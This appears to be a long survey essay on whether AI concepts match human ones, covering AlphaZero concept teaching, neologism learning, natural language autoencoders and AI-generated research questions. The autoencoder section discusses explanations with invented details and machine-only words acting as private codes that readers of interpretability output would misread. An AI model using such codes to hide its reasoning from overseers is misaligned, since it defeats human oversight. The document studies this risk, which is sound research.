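Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and AI concepts to widen as machines surpass us, though they accept that it could seem to narrow while machines were approaching human ability. They reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. People still cannot explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes drastically changes a model's response. They also argue that, by definition, we don't yet know how to do what only superhuman systems can do.

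That second argument doesn't fully support their conclusion, because a system could surpass people just by combining familiar concepts in longer chains, as the stronger player did in Edward's chess example.

Their objection does make it risky to extend the trend that Huh and colleagues found. The language models in that comparison were far below human experts at most tasks. We'd expect such models to grow more similar whether the gap between AI and human concepts is closing permanently or will close near human level and then reopen. Huh and colleagues also exempt special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts that would be useless for other tasks.

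### Direct comparisons with people

Researchers often compare human and machine concepts by showing three objects and asking which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains why the third object matters. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair milk with wine instead, because both are drinks. Many such choices show which similarities people notice in different contexts.

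In the full human dataset, 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgements about which of three photographed objects was the odd one out, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The dataset uses 1,854 objects, which form roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the number of judgements is less than half a percent of that total. To test a model, researchers can find which two of the three images the model represents most similarly and count the third as its choice. They can also ask the model directly, as in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026). The two methods can give different results because a model may represent a similarity that it doesn't use when answering.

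In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from language models and from models that also process images. They used the choices to place each object on 66 dimensions and found that people could interpret these dimensions. The models' arrangement of the objects also matched activity patterns in several areas of the human brain. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with ours but aren't identical.

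This is good evidence that models and people see many of the same similarities among everyday objects. It is weaker evidence that they have the same concepts, because a model and a person can make the same choice for different reasons. One might reject the table because it isn't food, and the other because it doesn't spoil.

The match is more uneven for words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. An early version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people well on properties such as emotion, but less well on how words relate to the senses and to bodily movement. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the improvement was associated with its additional training on images. A model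 trained only on text can miss some of what people learn about a rose by smelling one.

In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues used classic psychology experiments from the 1970s to compare the categories of language models with those of people. People treat some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin, for example, seems a better example of a bird than a penguin. The models formed broad categories much like the human ones but captured these finer differences poorly, which a test of whether they counted penguins as birds would have missed. They also seemed to favour a more compact statistical summary, while people keep more detail.

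The same year, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models didn't capture all the levels of human concepts, which range from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, to broad ones, such as between animals and tools. The researchers trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust others. The adjusted models agreed more with people and also did better on several other tasks. So researchers can bring a model's concepts closer to ours, but in this case greater scale alone had not done so.

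This kind of training also makes later tests harder to interpret. If researchers train a model to make human-like similarity judgements, a high score on those judgements shows that the training worked, but the model may still use other distinctions that the test doesn't measure.

### Searching for human concepts

Nearly all of these comparisons start from things that people already have words for. Neural networks could represent information in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them, perhaps because they look for familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle, attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe.

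If H is the set of human concepts and M is the set of a model's concepts, a study that looks for human concepts in the model estimates |H ∩ M| / |H|, the share of human concepts that the model has. To know how human-like the model is, we would need |H ∩ M| / |M|, the share of the model's concepts that people have. Suppose, unrealistically, that people had only 300 concepts and researchers found 270 of them in a model. The first share would be 90% however many concepts the model had, but the second would be 27% if the model had 1,000 concepts and 2.7% if it had 10,000.

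Methods that start without labels don't entirely avoid this bias. An automatic procedure can divide a model's activations into features, but researchers often judge the procedure by how many of those features they can label. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which such features matched readable properties of the input but had little effect on the model's computation. The features also depended heavily on how researchers had set up the procedure, so an easily labeled feature may reflect the method more than the model.

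An unbiased search would have to change the inputs as well as the method, because photographs of nameable objects can't reveal a distinction that matters only for other kinds of data. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which register a smell as a changing pattern across many gas sensors, and touch sensors that record how a surface deforms. Models that learn from such signals may make useful distinctions that people have no category for. For a general-purpose model, researchers could sample inputs at random from everything it handles, including computer code and long technical documents.

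Researchers would then select patterns by their effect on the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone could label them. They would also divide up the activations in several ways to see which patterns belong to the model and which come from the procedure. To test a label, someone who hadn't helped write it could use it to predict when the pattern would be active on new inputs. A label such as "violated expectations" might sound convincing and still fail this test.

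Researchers would also need to decide what counts as one pattern, and no way of deciding is neutral. One procedure might produce a single feature for birds while another produces separate features for robins, penguins and feathers, so the proportion of labelled features would depend on the procedure. Researchers would learn more by measuring how much of the model's behaviour they can reproduce using only the patterns they understand.

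## Can people learn a machine's concepts?

People can try to learn a model's concepts instead of waiting for those concepts to become more like their own. The owner of the four-state device did this when she learned to hear the hum after the AI had labelled enough cases for her. In the best-known attempt, four chess grandmasters tried to learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. A revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the number of puzzles behind each score. The researchers wanted concepts from the M − H region of Kim's diagram, where they also put move 37. Many of AlphaZero's concepts are outside that region because humans have them too. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that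 researchers could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it trained without human games. Schut and colleagues therefore needed a way to find the concepts that humans lack.

### Finding concepts that nobody had named

They assumed that AlphaZero stores a concept as a direction in its activations, z. A direction is a list of weights, v, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

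To find such directions without human labels, they used AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and chooses the most promising. Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line of play with lines the program had rejected, on the assumption that some concept explained the choice. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations t moves into the chosen and rejected lines, they looked for the weights that minimise

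|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

while satisfying

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t.

Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. If every weight were zero, the conditions would hold trivially, so the procedure has to exclude that solution. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and the inequality is reversed for these. The problem is *convex*, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than those close to it.

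Suppose there are three activations. After one move, they are (5, 2, 1) in the chosen line and (3, 1, 4) in the rejected one. After two moves, they are (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy both conditions, because 5 is more than 3 and 4 is more than 2. The weights (0, 1, 0) fail at the second move, and (0, 0, 1) fail at the first.

The method worked fairly well on concepts people already had. For a set of labelled strategic themes, the conditions held in about 92% of the test cases the researchers had set aside. To find new concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they searched only positions where it disagreed with a version of itself rated 75 points lower, a large gap at that level of play.

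Many of the resulting directions were familiar concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether another AI could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

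The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the first k directions in each set. If uᵢʰ are the directions from human games and uᵢᵃ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

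min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

Each term is the error left after the best possible rebuilding. For example, let v be (3, 4), with one human direction, (1, 0), and one AlphaZero direction, (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 3 but not the 4, which leaves an error of 4² = 16. AlphaZero's direction leaves an error of 3² = 9, so the score is 16 − 9 = 7. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

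The novelty filter compares games, though, not what the players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The 2023 paper names its four participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but doesn't show which scores belong to whom. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

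| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 paper gives the last score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16.

One concept combined gradually improving the placement of pieces with sharp tactics. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

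In another concept, space on the board matters more than extra pieces or pawns. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle based on this concept. In a new puzzle after the lesson, the same grandmaster rejected the right move because Black could stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably hadn't learned the concept.

### How much did they learn?

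The study reports that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice. Each before or after score is based on at most 16 puzzles, and the fourth player improved by a single puzzle.

The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three zeros and two losses, all in whole puzzles and averaging 0.85, can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the published figures. It may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks in the paper.

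The test with grandmasters also had no control group. Other grandmasters might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, because they could have learned to look for slow and odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They did include a control for the AI students, training some of them on random positions.

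The scores may also understate what the players learned. In their notes on the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a sensible standard in chess, where the program is far stronger than any person and anyone who doubts a move can play it out. In medicine or economics, people who learned to agree with a machine might only have learned to repeat its mistakes.

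Whether the players learned machine-only concepts is less clear. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, and only AlphaZero's way of combining them was new. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge", so this case fits their definition, but a new combination of familiar ideas is a weaker finding than a new distinction. They could have mixed up the puzzles and asked the players to sort them by concept, which would have tested directly whether the players had learned a new distinction.

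Very strong players can probably pick up some of AlphaZero's judgement from a few examples. We can't tell from this how many of its concepts people could learn, because the researchers tested only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could also learn.

### Locating a representation without knowing what it means

Schut and colleagues could locate concepts in AlphaZero and find positions that illustrated them, but had trouble describing them in words. They describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

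Pierucci and colleagues call these two tasks *identification* and *interpretation*. Their tests for candidate concepts cover only identification, which means locating a stable pattern that affects what the model does. Interpretation means explaining in human concepts what distinction the pattern represents. Researchers can still name a representation that nobody can interpret, using a number or a set of coordinates, to make sure they are all studying the same one.

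Interventions provide the strongest evidence for identification. Let Z be the representation, z its normal state and Y something measurable that happens later. Researchers shift Z by an amount δ and check whether

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

The word "do" means that researchers set the state themselves rather than waiting for it to occur. Y can be a property that means nothing to anyone, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a". Researchers can also try removing the representation, but setting its activations to zero may not remove it, because zero isn't necessarily the state in which the representation is absent.

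They can also map how representations relate to one another. Any two points in a model's activation space have a point halfway between them, so there is one between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Pierucci and colleagues point out that this isn't interesting in itself, but it would be if the model used that region in a stable way, because people have no idea what should be there.

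Researchers who have only identified a representation can switch it off but can't say what it tracks. By contrast, if the grandmasters did learn a concept, they could apply it to new puzzles without a name for it or access to AlphaZero's activations. Chess players know many things this way, so people may still be able to learn a concept by practice when researchers can't put it into words.

### Giving a concept a new word

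People sometimes invent a word when no existing one fits, as they did recently with "doomscrolling." Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried this with language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025).

A model stores each item in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Hewitt and colleagues froze everything in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and added one new word, whose embedding started as a copy of some unrelated word's. They then trained only the new embedding. Each training example had a question followed by "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It also had one answer with the quality they wanted and one ordinary answer. If e is the new embedding, training looks for

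min over e of the average of L(question, wanted answer, ordinary answer),

where the loss L falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely, both in itself and relative to the ordinary one.

The researchers did this for seven simple qualities, including brevity, flattery and being wrong. On average, the new word moved the model's answers 92% of the way from its ordinary ones to the training examples.

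They then asked the model what the word meant, though nothing in its training had described it. For the word it had learned from wrong answers, Gemma replied that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

A model can also make up a meaning, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word, which they call *plug-in evaluation*. If x is the resulting score, the description's success is

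(x − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, achieved 83% on average.

A description can score highly because it has the right effect, yet still explain the word poorly. The description of the wrong-answer word scored 127%. Its instructions were to reply with random words or strings of characters, refuse to engage and add misspellings. Following them certainly produces wrong answers, but the description would mislead a reader about the word, which simply meant "incorrect".

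### What is a "lack" answer?

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to make Gemma answer in one sentence, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms, which included "absence", "no" and "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemma's tiramisu recipe, for example, was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so on the measure above, "lack" went 65% of the way to them (27.1 / 41.7).

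The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model that had never been given the new embedding. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they affect models consistently, but people see no connection between the word and its effect. Both models came from Google, so this is weak evidence about machines in general.

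Brevity is an ordinary human concept, and "lack" was just an odd name for it. But "lack" is also an English word, so someone who asked Gemma to explain its behaviour and got this reply would probably be misled into thinking of answers with something missing. The plug-in test would seem to confirm that the explanation was good.

Some of the other synonyms probably reflect the procedure more than the model. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for a word that made it use "like" more often, but none of them had much effect when used in place of that word. The new word's embedding had started as a copy of the embedding for "single", and the synonyms seem to be left over from that. The synonyms for the flattery word included "unrivaled" and "unique", which might have the same origin, although "unrivaled" produced a quarter of the intended flattery.

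Hewitt and colleagues also tried a quality that would be hard for anyone to describe. They trained a new word to make Gemma produce answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. A person can therefore use the word to ask for this quality without being able to recognise it.

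Researchers started each of these words from a quality they had chosen. To name a concept that only a model has, they would first need examples of it, and AlphaZero's concept vectors show one way to get them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest another source, text that looks meaningless to people but can pass on traits from one model to a related one. A new word might capture what such text passes on.

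### Translating activations into English

Newer tools try to translate a model's internal state directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two modified copies of the model being studied. One copy receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training improves both copies at these tasks, and researchers read the paragraphs to interpret the activation.

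They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is lost in translation. Nobody knows how much of the lost part is noise, how much is familiar information that didn't fit into a short text, and how much, if any, is something English can't express.

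The explanations are often useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a Russian speaker, even though the question was in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

The researchers also tested whether the explanation describes something that affects the model's output. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words too. They then rebuilt activations from both versions of the explanation and added the difference to the model's state. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

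The explanations also contain invented details. If a text is about a dynasty, the explanation may mention a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Anthropic was less cautious in its public announcement, where it presented the technique as one that "does speak for itself".

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation only has to identify the right activation for the second copy to rebuild it. In their example, the explanation is that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first half. If so, deleting the second half would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim that moved the rebuilt activation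 no further from the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims usually harmed the rebuilding more than removing false ones. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, those claims were about the text the model had read, not about what it was doing with the text. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training, whereas we would expect it to fall if the score strongly rewarded accuracy.

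A high score doesn't even require much of an explanation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions in the text. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. When the researchers trained the second copy to work from the last 12 tokens instead of an explanation, it still scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant. Based on their other tests, they don't think copying is a major problem yet.

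Machine-only synonyms could also mislead people who read the autoencoder's text. Both halves of the autoencoder started as copies of the same model, so if one wrote "lack" to mean brevity, the other might well decode it correctly. The score would then be high, but a person would misread the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage private codes by penalising text that drifts from its initial style, but "lack" is an ordinary word, so the penalty might not prevent this use of it.

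### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Its output is a list of single words instead of paragraphs.

A small change in an activation affects everything the model computes afterwards. The *Jacobian* is a table of numbers that records how much each part of the final state changes for each small change in the activation. Researchers average this table over many positions in a thousand texts. For layer ℓ, the result is

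J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

The method multiplies an activation by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a final state into a score for each word. Because J_ℓ is averaged over many texts, effects peculiar to one text are removed, and the scores show what the activation tends to make the model say.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other inputs, the lens has shown that a model had detected a bug in code or a suspicious search result.

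The lens covers only concepts that match a single token, its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network's layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the set of representations it can find. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using this set, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but had much more trouble with complex reasoning. This suggests that such reasoning relies heavily on representations the model could put into words.

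This is encouraging for anyone who wants to follow a model's reasoning, but the words come from the model, which may not use them as people do.

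## Do AI systems ask questions of their own?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people chose the questions, such as the sums, chess puzzles and odd-one-out triplets, and the AI answered them. If AI systems also chose the questions, people could lose track of why anyone wanted the answers, as well as how the system reached them.

Asking a question can involve quite different abilities. A pupil who makes up practice problems before an exam is generating questions for a goal someone else has set. The head of a laboratory who can run only two of twenty possible experiments has to choose which questions are worth pursuing. More rarely, someone introduces a concept that makes a new question possible, as Landsteiner did with blood groups, which let doctors ask whether a donor and a patient were compatible. AI systems now generate questions well when the goal is set, and they help people choose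 which ones to pursue, mostly by suggesting and ranking ideas. There is much less evidence that they can introduce concepts that make new questions possible.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and rewarding correct solutions. People usually have to collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both wrote the problems and solved them.

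Each problem involves a short computer program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the right answer. The computer rejects the proposal if the program crashes or gives different results on two runs. Every task is therefore an exact question, and a computer can check the answer without anyone reading the task.

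The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If r is the share of correct answers in n attempts at a task, the proposer receives

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

With eight attempts, for example, a task that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. A task it always or never solves earns nothing, because the solver would learn little from it.

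The formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves. But the solver will often fail such a task all eight times, and then the proposer gets nothing. If the solver's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
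| 90% | 0.10 |

The proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best success rate for the proposer would be about 6%.

This reward takes the place of human interest and measures how difficult a task is for one solver at one moment. A task that earns 0.875 today earns nothing once the solver has mastered it, whereas mathematicians can stay interested in a theorem long after they have proved it. One of the model's programs calculated the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which people have used since antiquity, but an equally hard program that shuffled letters pointlessly would have earned the same reward.

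The method raised a small coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. But the proposer's skill at posing problems contributed little. In a test with a related model, Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, and the average fell only from 46.8 to 45.4.

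People also chose the subject (programming), the three types of task and the reward, and both models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. The proposer was free to choose exercises within those limits.

Later work changed both the reward and the source of the answers. In August 2025 Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced R-Zero, in which one copy of a model sets mathematics problems for another. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that agree with its most common answer, the main part of the proposer's reward is

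1 − 2|p − ½|.

R-Zero's reward for a question is highest when half the solver's attempts agree. No program checks the answers, so R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. As the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. Another system, SPICE, bases its questions on documents, so the answers don't depend on a vote by the solver. This also brings human interests back into the questions, because people wrote most of the documents about things that mattered to them.

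### Looking for ideas that nobody would have

A research question has to be worth answering as well as difficult. The physicist Mario Krenn uses programs to look for experiments that people have missed. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), he imagines a space of all physics experiments, with "a fantastic new microscope" at a random location. Most experiments in that space are presumably worthless, so a program searching it needs a way to recognise promising ones.

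In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) mapped the field of research on language models. They were looking for research directions that make sense given the existing literature but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose.

The researchers began with 16,068 papers. A language model reduced each paper to short statements about its methods, and the researchers grouped statements that expressed the same idea. This produced 273 "idea atoms", and a typical paper contains three or four of them. The researchers treated any set of three atoms as a possible research direction, which gave about 3.35 million directions.

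Two small models then scored each direction. The first had learned which atoms appear together in papers, so it gives a high *coherence* score to a set of atoms that resembles a real paper. The second had learned which atoms tend to appear in the same researcher's work. It compares a direction with the records of 39,791 authors, and the median score of the closest few is the direction's *availability*. The median prevents one author with unusually broad work from making a direction look available to a whole community.

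The researchers put both scores on a common scale, with z_C for coherence and z_U for *un*availability, and ranked the directions by

(1 − β)z_C + βz_U.

Suppose one direction is very coherent but only average in unavailability (z_C = 2, z_U = 0), and another is less coherent but more unavailable (z_C = 0.5, z_U = 1.5). With β = 0.2, the first scores 1.6 and the second 0.7. With β = 0.7, the value the researchers used to generate ideas, the first scores 0.6 and the second 1.2, so the second ranks higher. A language model then writes up the best sets as short proposals.

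To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the whole system from papers published before 2025. They ranked all 1,143,135 directions possible with this smaller collection and counted how many of the top 10,000 appeared in papers from 2025.

| β | Directions found, of 2,424 | Of these, never combined before |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
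| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by coherence alone predicted much of the next year's research, though mostly combinations that people had already tried. Giving some weight to unavailability found more of the new combinations. But at a weight of 0.6 the list did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers generated their ideas at 0.7, so this test gives little direct support for those ideas. A year is also too short to tell a good direction that is unlikely to occur to anyone from a bad one, since neither should turn up in that time. Artiles and colleagues accept that a proper test would take years.

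The researchers also compared 300 of the system's ideas with 300 each from Claude and Gemini. By a measure that discounts overlap, the system's ideas counted as 225 entirely different ideas. Claude's counted as 57 when it produced each one separately but 198 when it could see its whole list, so much of its repetition came from how the researchers had prompted it. Ten raters with postgraduate training gave the system's ideas and Claude's the same average quality score, 4.03. Random combinations still averaged 3.75, perhaps because Claude wrote up every proposal and can make almost any three atoms sound sensible.

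An automated research program then ran experiments on ten ideas from each source and developed them into full reports. Only two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, but eight of the ten reports based on them were. None of the system's ideas shifted toward interpretability. An AI can apparently start with an unusual question and gradually replace it with a familiar one during the research.

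The system can't distinguish a direction nobody has thought of from one that people have avoided as dangerous or tried without success and never published. It also can't produce new atoms, so its ideas contain only concepts already in the literature.

### What makes a conjecture interesting?

Mathematics has the longest record of programs that pose questions. A computer can produce true but pointless statements forever, so the people who wrote these programs had to decide what "interesting" means.

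Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and some 240 rules of thumb. It used the rules to vary concepts, for example by looking at extreme cases, and to score how interesting the results were. AM arrived at prime numbers by considering numbers with very few divisors. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But the rules contained much of Lenat's own taste. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown also attributed much of AM's success to its programming language, in which small changes to a short program often produce something mathematically meaningful.

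Graffiti, a computer program Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the 1980s, proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One of its conjectures was that the average distance between points is never greater than the size of the largest set of points in which no two are joined. Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

Graffiti later used a simple test to decide whether a conjecture was interesting. It kept a conjecture only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and gave a tighter limit for at least one of them than all the conjectures it already had. Suppose the program is looking for upper limits on a quantity that is 4, 6 and 9 in three graphs, and its best existing limits are 5, 6 and 12. A formula that gives 7, 8 and 10 passes because it improves the limit for the third graph. A formula that gives 6, 7 and 13 holds for all three graphs but improves none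 of the limits, so it is rejected. A formula that gives 5, 5 and 9 is also rejected, because it is false for the second graph.

This test is closer to what interests people than Absolute Zero's reward is, since it checks whether a statement adds to what is already known. But the result depends on which graphs are in the collection, and the test doesn't measure whether anyone has a reason to care about the quantity.

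Simon Colton's program HR, from the late 1990s, provides some evidence about whether AI systems can frame questions in new concepts. It combined existing concepts into new ones and scored them by features such as novelty and simplicity. One of its inventions was the *refactorable number*, which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. Anyone who can divide can learn this concept, and Colton later discovered that two mathematicians had already defined it in 1990.

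More recent systems learn to make conjectures instead of relying on hand-written rules. Zhao and colleagues cite Minimo (2024), which trains one agent to propose conjectures and another to prove them. It starts from the axioms of a subject and looks for statements that are provable but difficult, where difficulty is again measured relative to the solver.

The most celebrated AI results of 2026 mostly answered old questions. An OpenAI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and OpenAI later announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. An Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Claude then announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People had posed all three problems and, over decades, come to see them as important. These results show how well AI can answer questions, but they are no evidence that it can find equally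 important ones.

### Who chooses the questions now?

OpenAI is a useful case because its researchers have early access to the company's strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work, but the company said that "People still set our research priorities". People also judged which results to pursue.

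Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, including choosing directions. Use of the agents grew across the stages of research between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning. These findings reflect what researchers handed over, which may be less than the agents could do. They also come from a company with an interest in reassuring the public that people are in charge. This division of work may change, because OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

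Academic scientists divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a new area, but when they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. More than two-thirds used it for ideas (UA.News, *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*). All 1,819 had applied for free access to the latest models, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

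A laboratory can't test every idea that AI suggests. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Codreanu also acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good.

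As the backlog grows, choosing what to pursue matters more, and AI already helps with that too. In Google's Co-Scientist, agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that experts still chose which hypotheses to test in the lab.

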